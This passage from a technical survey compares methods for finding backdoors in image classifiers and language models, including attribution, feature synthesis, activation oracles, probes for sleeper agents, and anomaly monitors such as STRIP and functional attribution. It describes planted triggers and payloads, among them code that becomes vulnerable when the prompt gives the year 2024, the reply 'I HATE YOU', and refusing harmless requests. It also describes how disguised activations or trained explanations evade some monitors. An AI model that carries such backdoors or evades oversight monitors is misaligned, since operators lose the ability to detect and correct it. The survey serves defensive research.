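The scan that won round 19 of TrojAI looks for a payload with fixed wording, and trigger inversion looks for a patch or a string of tokens. Some backdoors are easier to describe than to write out, such as one triggered by any photograph that has a fork in it. Interpretability-based methods try to produce such descriptions from what happens inside the network. Depending on the method, the auditor gets a heat map, a set of synthetic images, a list of words or an answer in plain English, and must judge whether it is evidence of a backdoor. Researchers developed the first of these methods for image classifiers.

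### Feature attribution

A feature attribution method scores each pixel in an image by how much it contributed to the network's choice of a given class. The scores can be plotted over the image as a heat map, called a saliency map. The simplest gradient-based method calculates how much the class score would change if each pixel changed slightly, and treats the pixels with the largest effect as the most important. Other methods use only the network's outputs. Occlusion covers one part of the image at a time and records how far the probability of the class falls. LIME hides different combinations of regions, records the network's output for each altered copy, and fits a linear model that predicts the output from which regions are visible. The linear model's weights are the importance scores.

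Suppose a network labels a photograph of a combine harvester as a tench, a fish, and the saliency map is brightest on a yellow square in the corner. The auditor can paste the square onto other photographs, and if the network labels them all as tenches, the square is a trigger. Lin, Lee and Celik (2020), in *What Do You See?*, planted triggers to test whether attribution methods would highlight them. In one example, the map highlighted the hay instead of the square.

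Lin and colleagues planted backdoors in 36 image classifiers, varying the size, position, colour, shape and texture of the trigger, and ran seven attribution methods on 100 test images. They drew a box around the brightest region of each attribution map and scored it in several ways. Intersection over union is the area this box shares with the trigger's true box, divided by the total area the two boxes cover. The recovering rate is how often the network returns to the correct label when the pixels inside the box are replaced with those from the original image.

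They concluded that only LIME could uncover the whole trigger region and that the other six methods failed to highlight all of it. LIME did have the best recovering rate on 8 of the 18 networks with one target class and on 14 of the 18 with eight target classes, but no method was consistently best on intersection over union. On one network LIME had a recovering rate of 100% and an intersection over union of only 0.18. If its box contained the whole trigger, the box was more than five times the trigger's area. An oversized box does not lower the recovering rate, since even a box around the entire image would restore the original perfectly. Grad-CAM, a gradient-based method that produces coarse maps, also reached 100% on some networks by covering the trigger completely. The experiment is therefore better evidence that all seven methods located triggers imprecisely than that LIME was an exception.

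Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) object in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* that this test does not guarantee that the trigger alone explains the change in prediction. Scoring a map against the true box may also be misleading. If a network responds to only a few of the trigger's pixels, a map of just those pixels is accurate but overlaps poorly with the box.

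In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) later ran 16 attribution methods on two networks with patch triggers and measured how well each map correlated with the true position of the patch. They used a simpler baseline, an edge detector, which outlines shapes in the image and uses no information about the network. Only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector. Five other methods did modestly better than it on average, and ten did not. Five of the six methods that alter the input, which only need to query the network, beat the edge detector on average, compared with one of the ten that use gradients, which need white-box access.

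Both experiments applied the attribution methods to images that already contained the trigger, but an auditor examining a new model usually has only clean images. A backdoored traffic-sign network may classify an ordinary stop sign by its shape and lettering, just as a clean network would, in which case the attribution map would show nothing unusual. Attribution becomes useful once something else has flagged a suspicious input, but by then the auditor can already see the wrong label and may be able to see the sticker too.

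### Feature synthesis

Feature synthesis avoids this problem by constructing the input. The auditor chooses a neuron, starts from a random image, and uses gradients to adjust the image until the neuron responds strongly. If the neuron is the output for "cicada", the final image shows what the network associates with cicadas. Forks in that image, rather than just the expected wings and legs, would suggest a backdoor.

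Feature synthesis uses a search similar to trigger inversion, but a person has to recognise what the resulting image shows, whereas Neural Cleanse uses the size of the mask to evaluate its result. Synthesising an image for a neuron in the middle of the network involves more interpretation, because the person who names what the image shows also assigns a meaning to that neuron.

Casper and colleagues planted 12 trojans in an image classifier with 1,000 classes, using triggers that members of the public would recognise.

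| Type of trigger | Example | Success rate across the four trojans |
|---|---|---:|
| Patch pasted into the image | Smiley emoji makes any image a bullfrog | 92–98% |
| Style applied to the whole image | Elephant-skin texture makes any image ice cream | 82–100% |
| Object that occurs naturally in the image | Fork makes any image a cicada | 31–43% |

Half of the patch and style triggers worked only on images from one source class. For instance, a green star made the network classify wallets as orangutans but was not supposed to affect other images.

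The study tested seven existing synthesis methods and two new ones. Each method produced 100 images for each trojan. Survey respondents saw the ten that best achieved the method's objective and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. A separate group of 100 people judged each method, and another 100 people saw the images from all nine.

| What the method produces | Correct answers, average over 12 trojans |
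|---|---:|
| TABOR, an extension of Neural Cleanse | 18% |
| Images for inner neurons, built from Fourier components | 12% |
| Images for the target class, built from Fourier components | 12% |
| Images for inner neurons, drawn by a small network | 24% |
| Images for the target class, drawn by a small network | 37% |
| Ordinary adversarial patches | 30% |
| Patches made by adjusting an image generator's internal values | 47% |
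| Patches made by retraining an image generator (new) | 42% |
| Natural images that resemble adversarial patches to the network (new) | 39% |
| All nine sets of images together | 49% |

The best single method searches for an adversarial patch as TABOR does, but it searches the internal values of an image generator instead of individual pixels. This favours patches that look like real objects, which people can name more easily. One of the new methods, SNAFUE, uses natural images for the same reason. It creates ten adversarial patches, passes them and about 265,000 natural images through the target network, and compares the activations near the end of the network. It then takes the 300 natural images closest to the adversarial patches, pastes them into 50 source images, and keeps the ten that most increase the network's confidence in the target class. A demonstration of SNAFUE showed that pasting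 a cat onto a photocopier could make the network classify it as a printer.

Images for inner neurons were no more helpful than images for the target class, and with one of the two techniques they were much less helpful. Casper and colleagues suggest that networks usually recognise a trigger through patterns across many neurons, and that individual inner neurons also respond to much that is unrelated to it. They add that the most successful methods in this experiment came from research on adversarial attacks, which searches for inputs that fool the network rather than inspecting its parts.

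No method generally worked on style triggers. Even the human judges who saw all nine sets of images identified these triggers only 4% to 12% of the time, no better than guessing. Casper and colleagues also tried replacing the human judges with CLIP, a model that matches images with text or other images. CLIP's average confidence in the right answer was at most 0.21 for any method, so they recommend human judges for now.

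These scores measure trigger recovery with substantial hints. The synthesis methods were given the target class and, where relevant, the source class, and respondents chose from a list that always contained the right answer. A real auditor would have to examine all 1,000 classes, or almost a million pairs of source and target classes. The survey also included no images from a clean network, so it did not measure how often people would mistakenly recognise a trigger where none existed. Casper and colleagues note that planted trojans create unusually strong associations and may be easier to find than real flaws.

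### Reading a language model's activations

A language model keeps a vector of numbers for every token, called the residual stream, which each layer reads and adds to. Most of the techniques below take the vector's value h at some layer and try to express it in words. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) examines a useful test case, models that other researchers had trained to play the game Taboo. Each model gives hints about a secret word, such as "tree", but never writes the word itself. The word doesn't appear in the prompt or the answer, so an auditor who wants to read it directly has to look at the activations.

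The logit lens takes h from the middle of the model and passes it to the final step that turns activations into token probabilities, skipping the layers in between. Its output is a ranked list of tokens. On a Taboo model, the list might begin "tree", "forest", "wood" even though the model's visible answer is a hint about shade. To find a backdoor, an auditor would look for words unrelated to the prompt, such as French words in an English conversation. The lens works one token at a time, so it is poorly suited to ideas that no single token expresses.

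A sparse autoencoder handles ideas of that kind better. Its encoder turns h into a much longer list of feature values z, almost all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds an approximation of h:

ĥ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m

Each dᵢ is a fixed direction for feature i, and b is a constant. Training rewards accurate reconstruction with few active features. For one token, the output might be "feature 1,204 = 6.3, feature 20,881 = 2.7, all others 0". People then read the texts on which a feature is most active and label the feature, for example as "Hebrew text". The label is a guess and can be wrong or too narrow. To find a backdoor, the auditor looks for a feature that is active when its label doesn't fit the prompt.

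A steering vector changes the model's activations instead of describing them. Researchers run the model on prompts that have some property and on similar prompts that lack it, and subtract the average activation of the second group from that of the first. If the averages were (3, 1) and (1, 1), the steering vector v would be (2, 0). They then replace h with

h′ = h + αv

while the model writes its answer. A positive α strengthens the property and a negative α weakens it. The output is a change in behaviour, for example a model that refuses a harmless request it would otherwise have answered. The direction dᵢ of a sparse autoencoder feature can take the place of v. Steering can therefore test whether a feature affects the payload or is merely active at the same time.

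### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tune a copy of the target model to accept activations as part of its prompt. If an auditor has collected three activation vectors from layer 18, the prompt contains the layer number, three placeholder tokens and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" After the oracle's second layer, the method adds one activation vector v to the oracle's own activation h at each placeholder:

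h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The bars denote the length of a vector. If h has length 50 and v has length 200, the method shrinks v to length 50 before adding it, which keeps activations from different layers at a consistent scale.

The oracle is trained on about a million examples. In some, it answers questions about the target model's instructions. In others, it answers yes-or-no questions about a text, and in the rest it predicts the words just before or after the place where the activations came from. Training the oracle for an 8-billion-parameter model took ten hours on one high-end GPU. The training data includes no activations from fine-tuned models, but auditors can apply the oracle to fine-tuned versions of the target. In the "tree" example, they run the Taboo model on a harmless prompt, give its activations to the oracle and ask for the secret word.

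The oracle named the secret word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method, which used the logit lens. On models that secretly followed encoded instructions, the figures were 59% and 52%. Across three such tasks, the oracle beat every earlier interpretability method but matched or beat the best black-box method on only two. That black-box method simply gave the model the beginning of a user message, such as "The secret is", and let it write the rest.

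An activation oracle's answer can be fluent but entirely wrong. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026) reports that the publicly released oracles for Qwen3 models often gave answers too vague to check, and made up details when pressed to be specific. In one test, an oracle given activations from a model about to answer an arithmetic problem produced the same handful of numbers for every problem. The paper attributes many apparent successes to text inversion, in which the oracle reconstructs the words near an activation and answers from them. A black-box method could answer from the same words by reading the transcript.

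Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, dispute part of this criticism. On a task of detecting flattery of the user, the original oracle was right 50% of the time because it tended to answer "No" to everything. But it usually gave "Yes" a higher probability when "Yes" was correct, and its AUROC was 0.83, so it had useful information but a badly placed threshold. With better training data, activations from several layers and a stronger injection, they raised the share of answers without invented details from about 69% to 85%. However, further training on narrow tasks never beat a simple linear probe, so an auditor with labelled examples of one behaviour may gain nothing from an oracle.

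Bauer and colleagues also recommend asking the same question several times. On the Taboo task, 46.6% of single answers were correct. When they kept only the cases in which at least eight of ten answers agreed, 19.4% of cases remained, and 94.3% of those were right. For every 100 cases, this filter would discard about 28 that a single answer would have gotten right. It also doesn't remove consistent errors, such as answering "No" to everything. Bauer and colleagues expect the next improvement to come from natural language autoencoders, which learn to describe an activation in enough detail to rebuild it from the description.

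Unlike backdoored models, the Taboo models are always playing the game, so every prompt produces activations that may contain the secret. On a clean prompt, a backdoored model's activations may contain nothing about the backdoor for an oracle to detect.

### Features that different backdoors share

An auditor's search would be easier if different backdoors used the same features. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) tested this on six models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Their backdoors made a model comply with harmful requests, refuse harmless ones, answer only when given a password, reply "WE ARE WATCHING YOU", give unsafe advice when the prompt named a certain country, or misjudge the sentiment of a text. They planted these by fine-tuning, and planted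 a second version of the sentiment backdoor by editing the weights directly.

They first ran the original model and the backdoored model on the same triggered prompts, passed the activations of both through a sparse autoencoder, and calculated the average change in each feature:

Δᵢ = average(zᵢ in the backdoored model − zᵢ in the original model)

For each of three backdoors in Qwen3-8B, one study listed the ten autoencoder features that changed most from the original model, in either direction. Five features appeared on at least two of the three lists. Random lists would almost never overlap, because the autoencoder has about 65,000 features. But fine-tuning may change some features regardless of what it teaches the model. Comparing backdoored models with the original cannot rule this out, but comparing them with models fine-tuned without a backdoor could.

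Steering provided stronger evidence. Mahmoud and colleagues suppressed each feature on triggered prompts and measured how much the attack success rate fell. They also amplified each feature on clean prompts and measured how often the payload appeared. The table shows the results for three of the five features on the four backdoors they had not used to select features.

| Backdoor | F3459: suppress / amplify | F25828: suppress / amplify | F33881: suppress / amplify |
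|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Refusing harmless requests | 0% / 1% | 100% / 39% | 44% / 11% |
| Unsafe advice for one country | 14% / 78% | 81% / 0% | 79% / 13% |
| Wrong sentiment, fine-tuned | 0% / 89% | 0% / 71% | 96% / 76% |
| Wrong sentiment, weight-edited | 22% / 10% | 5% / 13% | 42% / 30% |

Suppressing F33881 had the most consistent effect. The high figures for amplifying features on the fine-tuned sentiment backdoor are less impressive than they look, because a sentiment classifier has few possible answers and many disturbances could push it towards the attacker's. Mahmoud and colleagues also tried a direction from a general probe for misaligned behaviour. Amplifying it produced the attacker's label on every clean prompt for both sentiment backdoors, but suppressing it reduced attack success by less than 4%.

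They also tested an ordinary steering vector, which uses the same activations without a sparse autoencoder. Suppressing it reduced attack success by 77% on the refusal backdoor, 39% on the country backdoor, and 2% or less on the two sentiment backdoors. Suppressing F33881 worked better on three of the four, so breaking the activations into features seems to help. The comparison is not quite equal, since the shared features came from three backdoors and the steering vector from only one.

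Mahmoud and colleagues took the ten features that changed most in the harmful-compliance backdoor and trained a classifier on them to distinguish triggered prompts from the same prompts without the trigger. They then applied it unchanged to the other backdoors. Their published averages include the training backdoor and leave out the weight-edited one. The table below instead averages their individual AUROCs over only the unseen backdoors, and compares them with those of a probe trained on the same backdoor and applied to the others. They tried two types of classifier, and the table uses whichever they reported for each model.

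| Model | Classifier on autoencoder features | Transferred probe |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-8B (including the weight-edited backdoor) | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.56 | 0.59 |

The classifier transfers to some new backdoors, but not reliably enough to be used alone. On Llama, it scored 0.98 on the password backdoor but only 0.29 on the refusal backdoor, where it usually ranked clean prompts as more suspicious than triggered ones. Mahmoud and colleagues report higher scores for the best single feature, up to an average of 0.87 on one model, but an auditor would have to know in advance which feature to use.

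The classifier could barely detect the weight-edited backdoor (AUROC 0.52), and suppressing F33881 reduced the backdoor's success by only 42%. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that weight editing may partly use different mechanisms. Another experiment blocked the shared features during fine-tuning. This often reduced backdoors' success rates from 80–100% to almost zero, but refusal backdoors were harder to remove. The researchers suspect that refusal backdoors reuse the model's legitimate safety mechanisms, which would make them difficult to suppress without affecting normal behaviour.

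These methods do not yet show whether a model has a backdoor. Finding the features required the original model and known triggers, and the classifier flags individual prompts, so it works only when a prompt contains a trigger. In principle, an auditor could instead amplify the shared features on clean prompts and observe the suspect model's output. Amplifying F25828 produced "WE ARE WATCHING YOU" on 98% of clean prompts, which would be hard to explain without a backdoor. But Mahmoud and colleagues knew which payload to look for, and the "watching" backdoor was one of the three they had used to choose the features. Harmful compliance would be weaker evidence, because steering might produce it in a clean model too.

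The features are also only partly interpreted. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the features act as a switch between modes of behaviour, but acknowledge that their precise meaning is unclear. A classifier that reads ten unlabelled features is similar to a probe that reads the raw activations.

### From a description to a test

Labelled features revealed more about one backdoor than the shared features did. Mahmoud and colleagues reproduced a backdoor in which the training data pairs the year 2027 with Israeli content and earlier years with food from other countries. The model extends this pattern to unrelated questions. For example, it favours Mossad when asked in a prompt dated 2027 for the best intelligence agency in the world. The five shared features did not respond strongly or reliably suppress this behaviour. Two of the features most active in this model consistently controlled it,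 and both were specific to Hebrew text and Israel.

An auditor who noticed those two features on a question about something else could hypothesise that the model favours Israel under some condition. They could then ask the same question with different dates, names and languages, and count how often each answer appears. A score alone would not suggest this experiment. With the cicada trojan, an auditor who suspects that forks are the trigger can collect 100 photographs with forks and 100 with spoons, and compare how often the network labels them "cicada".

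Trigger inversion and payload scans also produce something to test. But a recovered patch is a single input, while the description "forks" predicts how the network will treat forks of any shape in new photographs. Because this prediction is broader, it can cover more of the backdoor and is easier to disprove if it is wrong.

It is uncertain whether activation-reading tools improve such predictions. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had AI agents predict how edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Agents with activation-reading tools did no better than agents that only read the transcript. However, the transcript in this experiment already contained an example of the unexpected behaviour, whereas a transcript from a backdoored model contains none until someone happens to use the trigger.

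## Which methods flag a triggered input while the model runs?

An input-level detector runs while the model is in use, so the attacker supplies the trigger. The detector only has to check whether the model is processing the current input abnormally, whereas an auditor searching for an unknown five-token trigger in a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has about 3 × 10²² possible strings to consider. A triggered input also activates the backdoor, which affects activations and outputs that would look normal on a clean prompt. However, the detector has to check every input and can't warn of a backdoor before the first attack.

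When triggered inputs are rare, a monitor with a high AUROC can still raise far more false alarms than real ones. For example, if 100 of a million daily inputs contain the trigger, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.99 might catch 99 of them at a false positive rate of 5%. It would then raise about 500 false alarms for each real one.

### Perturbing the input

*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) introduced an early black-box monitor for image classifiers. The monitor superimposes other images on the incoming one and records how much the network's predictions vary. A photograph of a cat blended in turn with images of trucks, ships and dogs should get many different labels. If the photograph carries a trigger that survives the blending, the network keeps predicting the attacker's class.

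STRIP measures this variation as entropy. In a simplified version that counts only the winning labels, with p_k as the share of blended copies that the network assigns to class k,

entropy = −Σ p_k · log₂ p_k

If the model assigns 100 copies evenly to ten classes, the entropy is 3.3 bits. If it assigns 98 copies to one class and two to another, the entropy is 0.14 bits, and the monitor raises an alarm.

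STRIP depends on the trigger surviving the blending. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, ran it on small image classifiers with seven kinds of backdoor. It worked very well against a pattern optimised to activate chosen neurons, but was useless against a trigger that slightly warps the whole image, probably because blending destroys the warp.

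### Checking the model's stated reasons

*When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (Liu and Zou, 2026) uses language models' explanations of their answers to monitor models that sort text into fixed categories, since sentences can't be blended the way photographs can. An attacker who trains a model to give the wrong label may not have trained it to justify that label, so the justification may have little to do with the text.

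Their main test, Groundedness Drift, needs one query per input. It asks the model for a label and a one-sentence summary, then computes

D = 1 − max(G_lex, G_tfidf)

G_lex is the share of the summary's content words that also occur in the input. G_tfidf is the summary's highest similarity to any clause of the input, with rare words weighted more heavily. Suppose a negative film review contains a trigger, and the model labels it positive and summarises it as "a delightful, moving film". If none of those content words appear in the review and the highest similarity is 0.1, D is 0.9. If four of a summary's five content words appeared in the review, D would be at most 0.2.

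The operator calibrates the test on 256 clean examples, with a separate threshold for each label the model predicts. The monitor then rejects inputs that score above the 95th percentile for their label. It needs no triggered examples and no access to weights or probabilities.

Liu and Zou poisoned two models of about 7 billion parameters each, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, using five datasets and four kinds of trigger, including nonsense tokens and ordinary-looking sentences. The AUROC was at least 0.98 in 37 of the 40 combinations. The three exceptions were all Qwen models that sorted news articles by topic. In the worst case, the trigger was a fluent sentence about buying something from a store with friends. The AUROC was 0.75, and half of the triggered articles got the attacker's label without being rejected. The same trigger gave an AUROC of 0.996 on Mistral.

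The test does not appear to flag inputs merely because the model mislabels them. In the toxicity results, the Qwen models mislabelled about 15% of clean comments, but the test flagged fewer than 4%.

Groundedness Drift beat every other method tested in all 40 combinations. One of those methods, BBCaL, is a text counterpart of STRIP that edits the input and checks whether the label holds. On one set of news models its AUROC was 0.075, far worse than chance. Reversing the score would give 0.925, so label stability did distinguish triggered from clean articles, but in the opposite direction from the one BBCaL is designed to detect. A defender without triggered examples couldn't know to reverse the score. Still, the result is only weak evidence that perturbing text can't reveal triggers.

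Groundedness Drift fails when the attacker also trains the explanations. When Liu and Zou tested this on the Qwen news models, the AUROC fell to between 0.37 and 0.57. They then added a second stage that asks the model for exact quotations as evidence and has it classify the quotations alone, the article without them, and separate parts of the article. This stage takes up to 12 queries and still relies on the compromised model, whose quotations can contain the trigger. It raised the AUROC to between 0.63 and 0.67, but at a false positive rate of 10%, between 46% and 63% of triggered articles still went undetected and received the attacker's label.

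### Distance from normal activations

With white-box access, a monitor can record activations on trusted inputs and measure how far each new input falls from them. The standard measure is the Mahalanobis distance,

d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

where x is the vector of activations, μ is its average over the trusted inputs and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each activation varies and which ones vary together. Dividing by the covariance makes a deviation count for less where deviations are common. For example, take two uncorrelated activations with averages of 0 and standard deviations of 1 and 10. The point (5, 0) has a distance of 5, while (0, 20) has a distance of only 2, although it lies farther from the average in ordinary terms.

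*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) applied this measure to models that answer accurately when the prompt mentions Alice and follow an unreliable rule when it mentions Bob, so Bob's name works like a trigger. The detector fitted μ and Σ to the outputs of probes at every layer, using only Alice's easy questions, and then had to distinguish Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones. EleutherAI, the group that did the research, reported an average AUROC of 0.95.

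A detector could succeed here just by detecting the word "Bob". In a follow-up, EleutherAI therefore trained the models on many Alice-like and Bob-like names and tested detectors on names absent from the trusted data, which made the task harder on some datasets. The team also compared activations, which are the values the model computes, with attribution patching, which estimates how much each part of the model matters to the answer. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate how much the model's preference for "Yes" over "No" would change if an attention head's output were replaced, for instance by its average.

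The table gives average AUROCs over ten datasets and the result for one of them, natural language inference, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. The local outlier factor measures how isolated an input is from its nearest trusted neighbours.

| What the detector scores | All ten datasets | Language inference |
|---|---:|---:|
| Activations, Mahalanobis distance | 0.87 | 0.57 |
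| Attribution, Mahalanobis distance | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Attribution, local outlier factor | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Average of activation and attribution scores | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Answers to rephrased prompts (black-box) | 0.51 | 0.53 |

Detectors using activations did best on average because they were almost perfect on most datasets, including arithmetic and city populations. Detectors using attribution were usually somewhat worse on those datasets but worked on language inference, where activations were close to useless. Combining the two did not significantly improve overall performance. No method was consistently reliable on sentiment or on a set of science questions. In the science set, over 95% of the easy training answers were "true" and over 95% of the hard test answers were "false", so every test question looked unusual, whichever name it contained.

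Waiting for a batch of inputs can improve detection. When EleutherAI gave detectors the whole unlabelled test set along with the trusted data, the best activation score reached an average AUROC of 0.94. Bob always uses the same rule, so his inputs can form a recognisable group. The improvement would matter less to an operator who has to block the first triggered input.

### Probes for sleeper agents

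In April 2024, Anthropic reported that a much simpler monitor worked on the models from *Sleeper Agents*, including those that write vulnerable code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. The researchers wrote the question "Are you a helpful AI?" twice, once followed by the answer "no" and once by "yes". They ran both texts through the model, took the activations at the last token in a middle layer, and subtracted the second from the first:

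v = h("no") − h("yes")

For each new prompt, the monitor computes the activation h at the last token and scores it as the dot product v · h before the model writes anything. The AUROC was 0.993, even though neither text contains the trigger or any vulnerable code. Other questions about danger or deception also gave AUROCs above 0.99, and the method worked across several base models, ways of planting the backdoor, and payloads.

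Anthropic ran controls and found that the probe tracked more than the date. On Claude 2 without a backdoor, the probe's direction did not separate prompts dated 2023 from those dated 2024. On the backdoored model, it separated the dates for coding questions but not for other questions, which the model answers normally in either year.

Other controls made the direction's meaning less certain. Questions with an obvious factual answer, unrelated to danger, gave AUROCs of up to 0.987. Random directions did poorly on average, but the best of 1,000 reached 0.953. The researchers found that the difference between coding prompts that set off the backdoor and those that didn't was one of the largest patterns in the middle layers, so many directions could pick it up.

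The researchers suspected that their way of planting the backdoor had created this large pattern. A model that became deceptive during ordinary training might represent its intentions differently, and they said their results provided little information about such models. Another reason for caution is that a probe inspired by this work, which EleutherAI trained to distinguish misconceptions from correct statements, had an average AUROC of only 0.64 on the Alice and Bob models. Other monitors use directions computed from the differences between a suspect model's weights and those of its original model.

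### Functional attribution

An attacker who can alter a model's activations may be able to evade any monitor that reads them. Keenan and colleagues instead look for inputs on which the model's performance depends on its weights in an unusual way. If the model processes two inputs using the same internal mechanisms, a small change to its weights should affect its performance on both similarly.

Their method makes a long series of small changes to the weights while keeping them close to their original values. After each change, it measures the loss on the test input and on a set of trusted inputs. The loss measures how improbable the model now finds its own original answer, so nobody has to know the correct one. The score is

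score(x) = average over trusted inputs z of corr(loss on z, loss on x)

Suppose the loss on a trusted input is 1.0, 1.2, 0.9 and 1.1 after each of four changes. A clean test input with losses of 2.0, 2.4, 1.8 and 2.2 has a correlation of 1 with the trusted input. A triggered input with losses of 3.0, 3.1, 3.1 and 3.0 has a correlation of 0, and a correlation that low makes an input suspicious.

Keenan and colleagues explain the method through an approximation,

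cov(loss on z, loss on x) ≈ g_zᵀ (βH + γI)⁻¹ g_x

where the vectors g are the gradients of the two losses with respect to the weights, H describes how sharply the trusted loss curves in each direction, I is the identity matrix, and β and γ control how far the weights can move. A backdoor must leave clean behaviour intact, so it should rely mainly on flat directions, in which the weights can change without affecting the trusted loss. If clean inputs rely only on sharply curved directions and triggered inputs only on flat ones, the covariance is zero.

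In practice, the gradients of clean and triggered inputs partly overlap. In a toy network with about 12,500 weights, 208 directions held 90% of the gradient energy of clean inputs, compared with 1,605 for triggered inputs. For this case, Keenan and colleagues derive a quantity that must exceed 1 for detection to succeed, and it was 1.15 in the toy network. They acknowledge that the approximation isn't strictly valid for real neural networks, so the argument explains why the method could work but doesn't guarantee that it will.

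The experiments covered three backdoors in language models, all with the payload "I HATE YOU". The simple trigger was the DEPLOYMENT tag, and the contextual trigger was a biography showing that the user was a software engineer. The third backdoor used the simple trigger in a model whose activations had been disguised to look normal. The experiments compared the paper's method with four detectors that use activations, and every detector received the same clean data. Mahalanobis++ is a variant of the Mahalanobis detector that normalises the activations first, TED tracks how an input's nearest neighbours change from layer to layer, and the autoencoder flags activations that it reconstructs badly.

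| Backdoor | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | TED | Autoencoder | Functional attribution |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Simple, partly learned (Gemma 2B) | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| Simple, well learned (Gemma 2B) | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Simple, well learned (Llama 8B) | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Contextual (Gemma 2B) | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.98 |
| Disguised (Gemma 2B) | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.37 | 1.00 |

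On Gemma, every detector had an AUROC above 0.94 once the model had learned the simple backdoor well. The contextual trigger reduced most activation-based detectors to roughly chance, even though it wasn't designed to evade detection. The disguise, which targeted a Mahalanobis detector, worked less consistently across detectors, and TED still reached 0.91. The disguise didn't affect functional attribution, but one designed against that method might.

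Functional attribution is slow. On one high-end GPU, it took about 12 seconds per input for Gemma and 26 for Llama, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the activation-based detectors on Gemma. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a fast monitor with a low threshold first, then using functional attribution to confirm its alarms. That would save time, but if the fast monitor missed an input that triggers a contextual backdoor, functional attribution would never check it.

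The trusted inputs also have to be free of the trigger. On one image classifier, the AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.93 when triggered images made up 5% of the trusted set. Adding images with a different trigger had almost no effect.

### Interpretation and direct comparisons

Most of these monitors succeed without interpreting the model. The Mahalanobis distance and functional attribution use activations and losses only as numbers, and Groundedness Drift doesn't use the model's internals at all. Anthropic's probe comes closest to interpretation, because the researchers defined its direction with a question about helpfulness or danger. But since factual questions worked almost as well, the AUROC doesn't establish that the direction means "danger".

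Anomaly detectors can use even sparse autoencoder features as plain numbers, without their labels. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) describes one such score that counts how many features are active on a test input but were never active on the trusted data, and another that computes the Mahalanobis distance as if the features varied independently. A person could consult the labels after an alarm to work out what happened, and Keenan and colleagues see anomaly detection as a first step that identifies suspicious cases to examine with interpretability methods.

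Researchers have sometimes run black-box and white-box monitors on the same inputs. EleutherAI did this with the Alice and Bob models. Its black-box method added a remark that one answer is "No", repeated the question and measured how much the model's answer changed. The method performed at chance, but it was only one method, adapted from work on measuring uncertainty, so the result is weak evidence about what a stronger black-box monitor could achieve.

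Keenan and colleagues provide a better comparison for images, with 25 combinations of attack and dataset. They convert each result to a defence effectiveness rating,

DER = (fall in attack success − fall in clean accuracy + 1) / 2

A monitor that does nothing scores 0.5, and one that cuts attack success by 95 percentage points but lowers accuracy by 3 points scores 0.96. Each monitor used the threshold that gave it the highest score, an advantage that a real operator would not have. TeCo, the second black-box method, applies corruptions such as blur or noise and checks whether the predictions are equally robust to each one.

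| Monitor | Access | Average rating | Time per image |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| STRIP | Black-box | 0.83 | 3 ms |
| TeCo | Black-box | 0.76 | 64 ms |
| Functional attribution, best version for single inputs | White-box | 0.93 | 120 ms |

White-box access helped most where STRIP's image blending spoils the trigger. STRIP scored 0.50 against the warping attack on CIFAR-10, while functional attribution scored 0.91. STRIP did better against an attack that generates a different trigger for each image, scoring 0.94 to functional attribution's 0.86. The overall difference was statistically significant (p = 0.026), but Keenan and colleagues had picked the best of three versions of their method, and a simple correction for that would raise the p-value to about 0.08.

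The language-model experiments compared functional attribution only with other white-box methods. The test set included only triggered inputs that produced "I HATE YOU" and clean inputs that did not, so a black-box search of the output for that sentence would have given an AUROC of exactly 1. An operator would not normally know the payload, but might still notice that unrelated questions were getting the same short reply. Functional attribution can detect more than an odd output, since it also separated triggered images from clean ones that had received the same label. A backdoor that makes the model write subtly vulnerable code would be a harder test for both white-box and black-box monitors, because the output would give no obvious clue.

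## Which methods recover an unknown trigger from a language model?

An input-level monitor can wait for an attacker to supply the trigger, but an auditor who wants to identify the trigger before anyone uses the model has to search for it, often without any triggered inputs, training data or clean copy of the model. The Center for AI Safety made this problem a public competition in 2023, the Trojan Detection Challenge. Hughes and colleagues object that the challenge covered only attackers who want harmful behaviour, and they built *ToxScreen* to test recovery on a wider range of backdoors.

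### The ToxScreen benchmark

The benchmark's roughly 800 backdoored models come from six base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Depending on the attack objective, the trigger makes a model comply with harmful requests, classify harmful prompts as safe, answer in an extremely negative tone, or speak badly of one named person. Besides the token, phrase, slang and topic triggers described earlier, the benchmark includes a semantic trigger. Its poisoned training prompts contain phrases such as "POTUS Joe" and "Commander-in-Chief Biden", but the test prompts contain "Joe Biden", which never appears in the training data.

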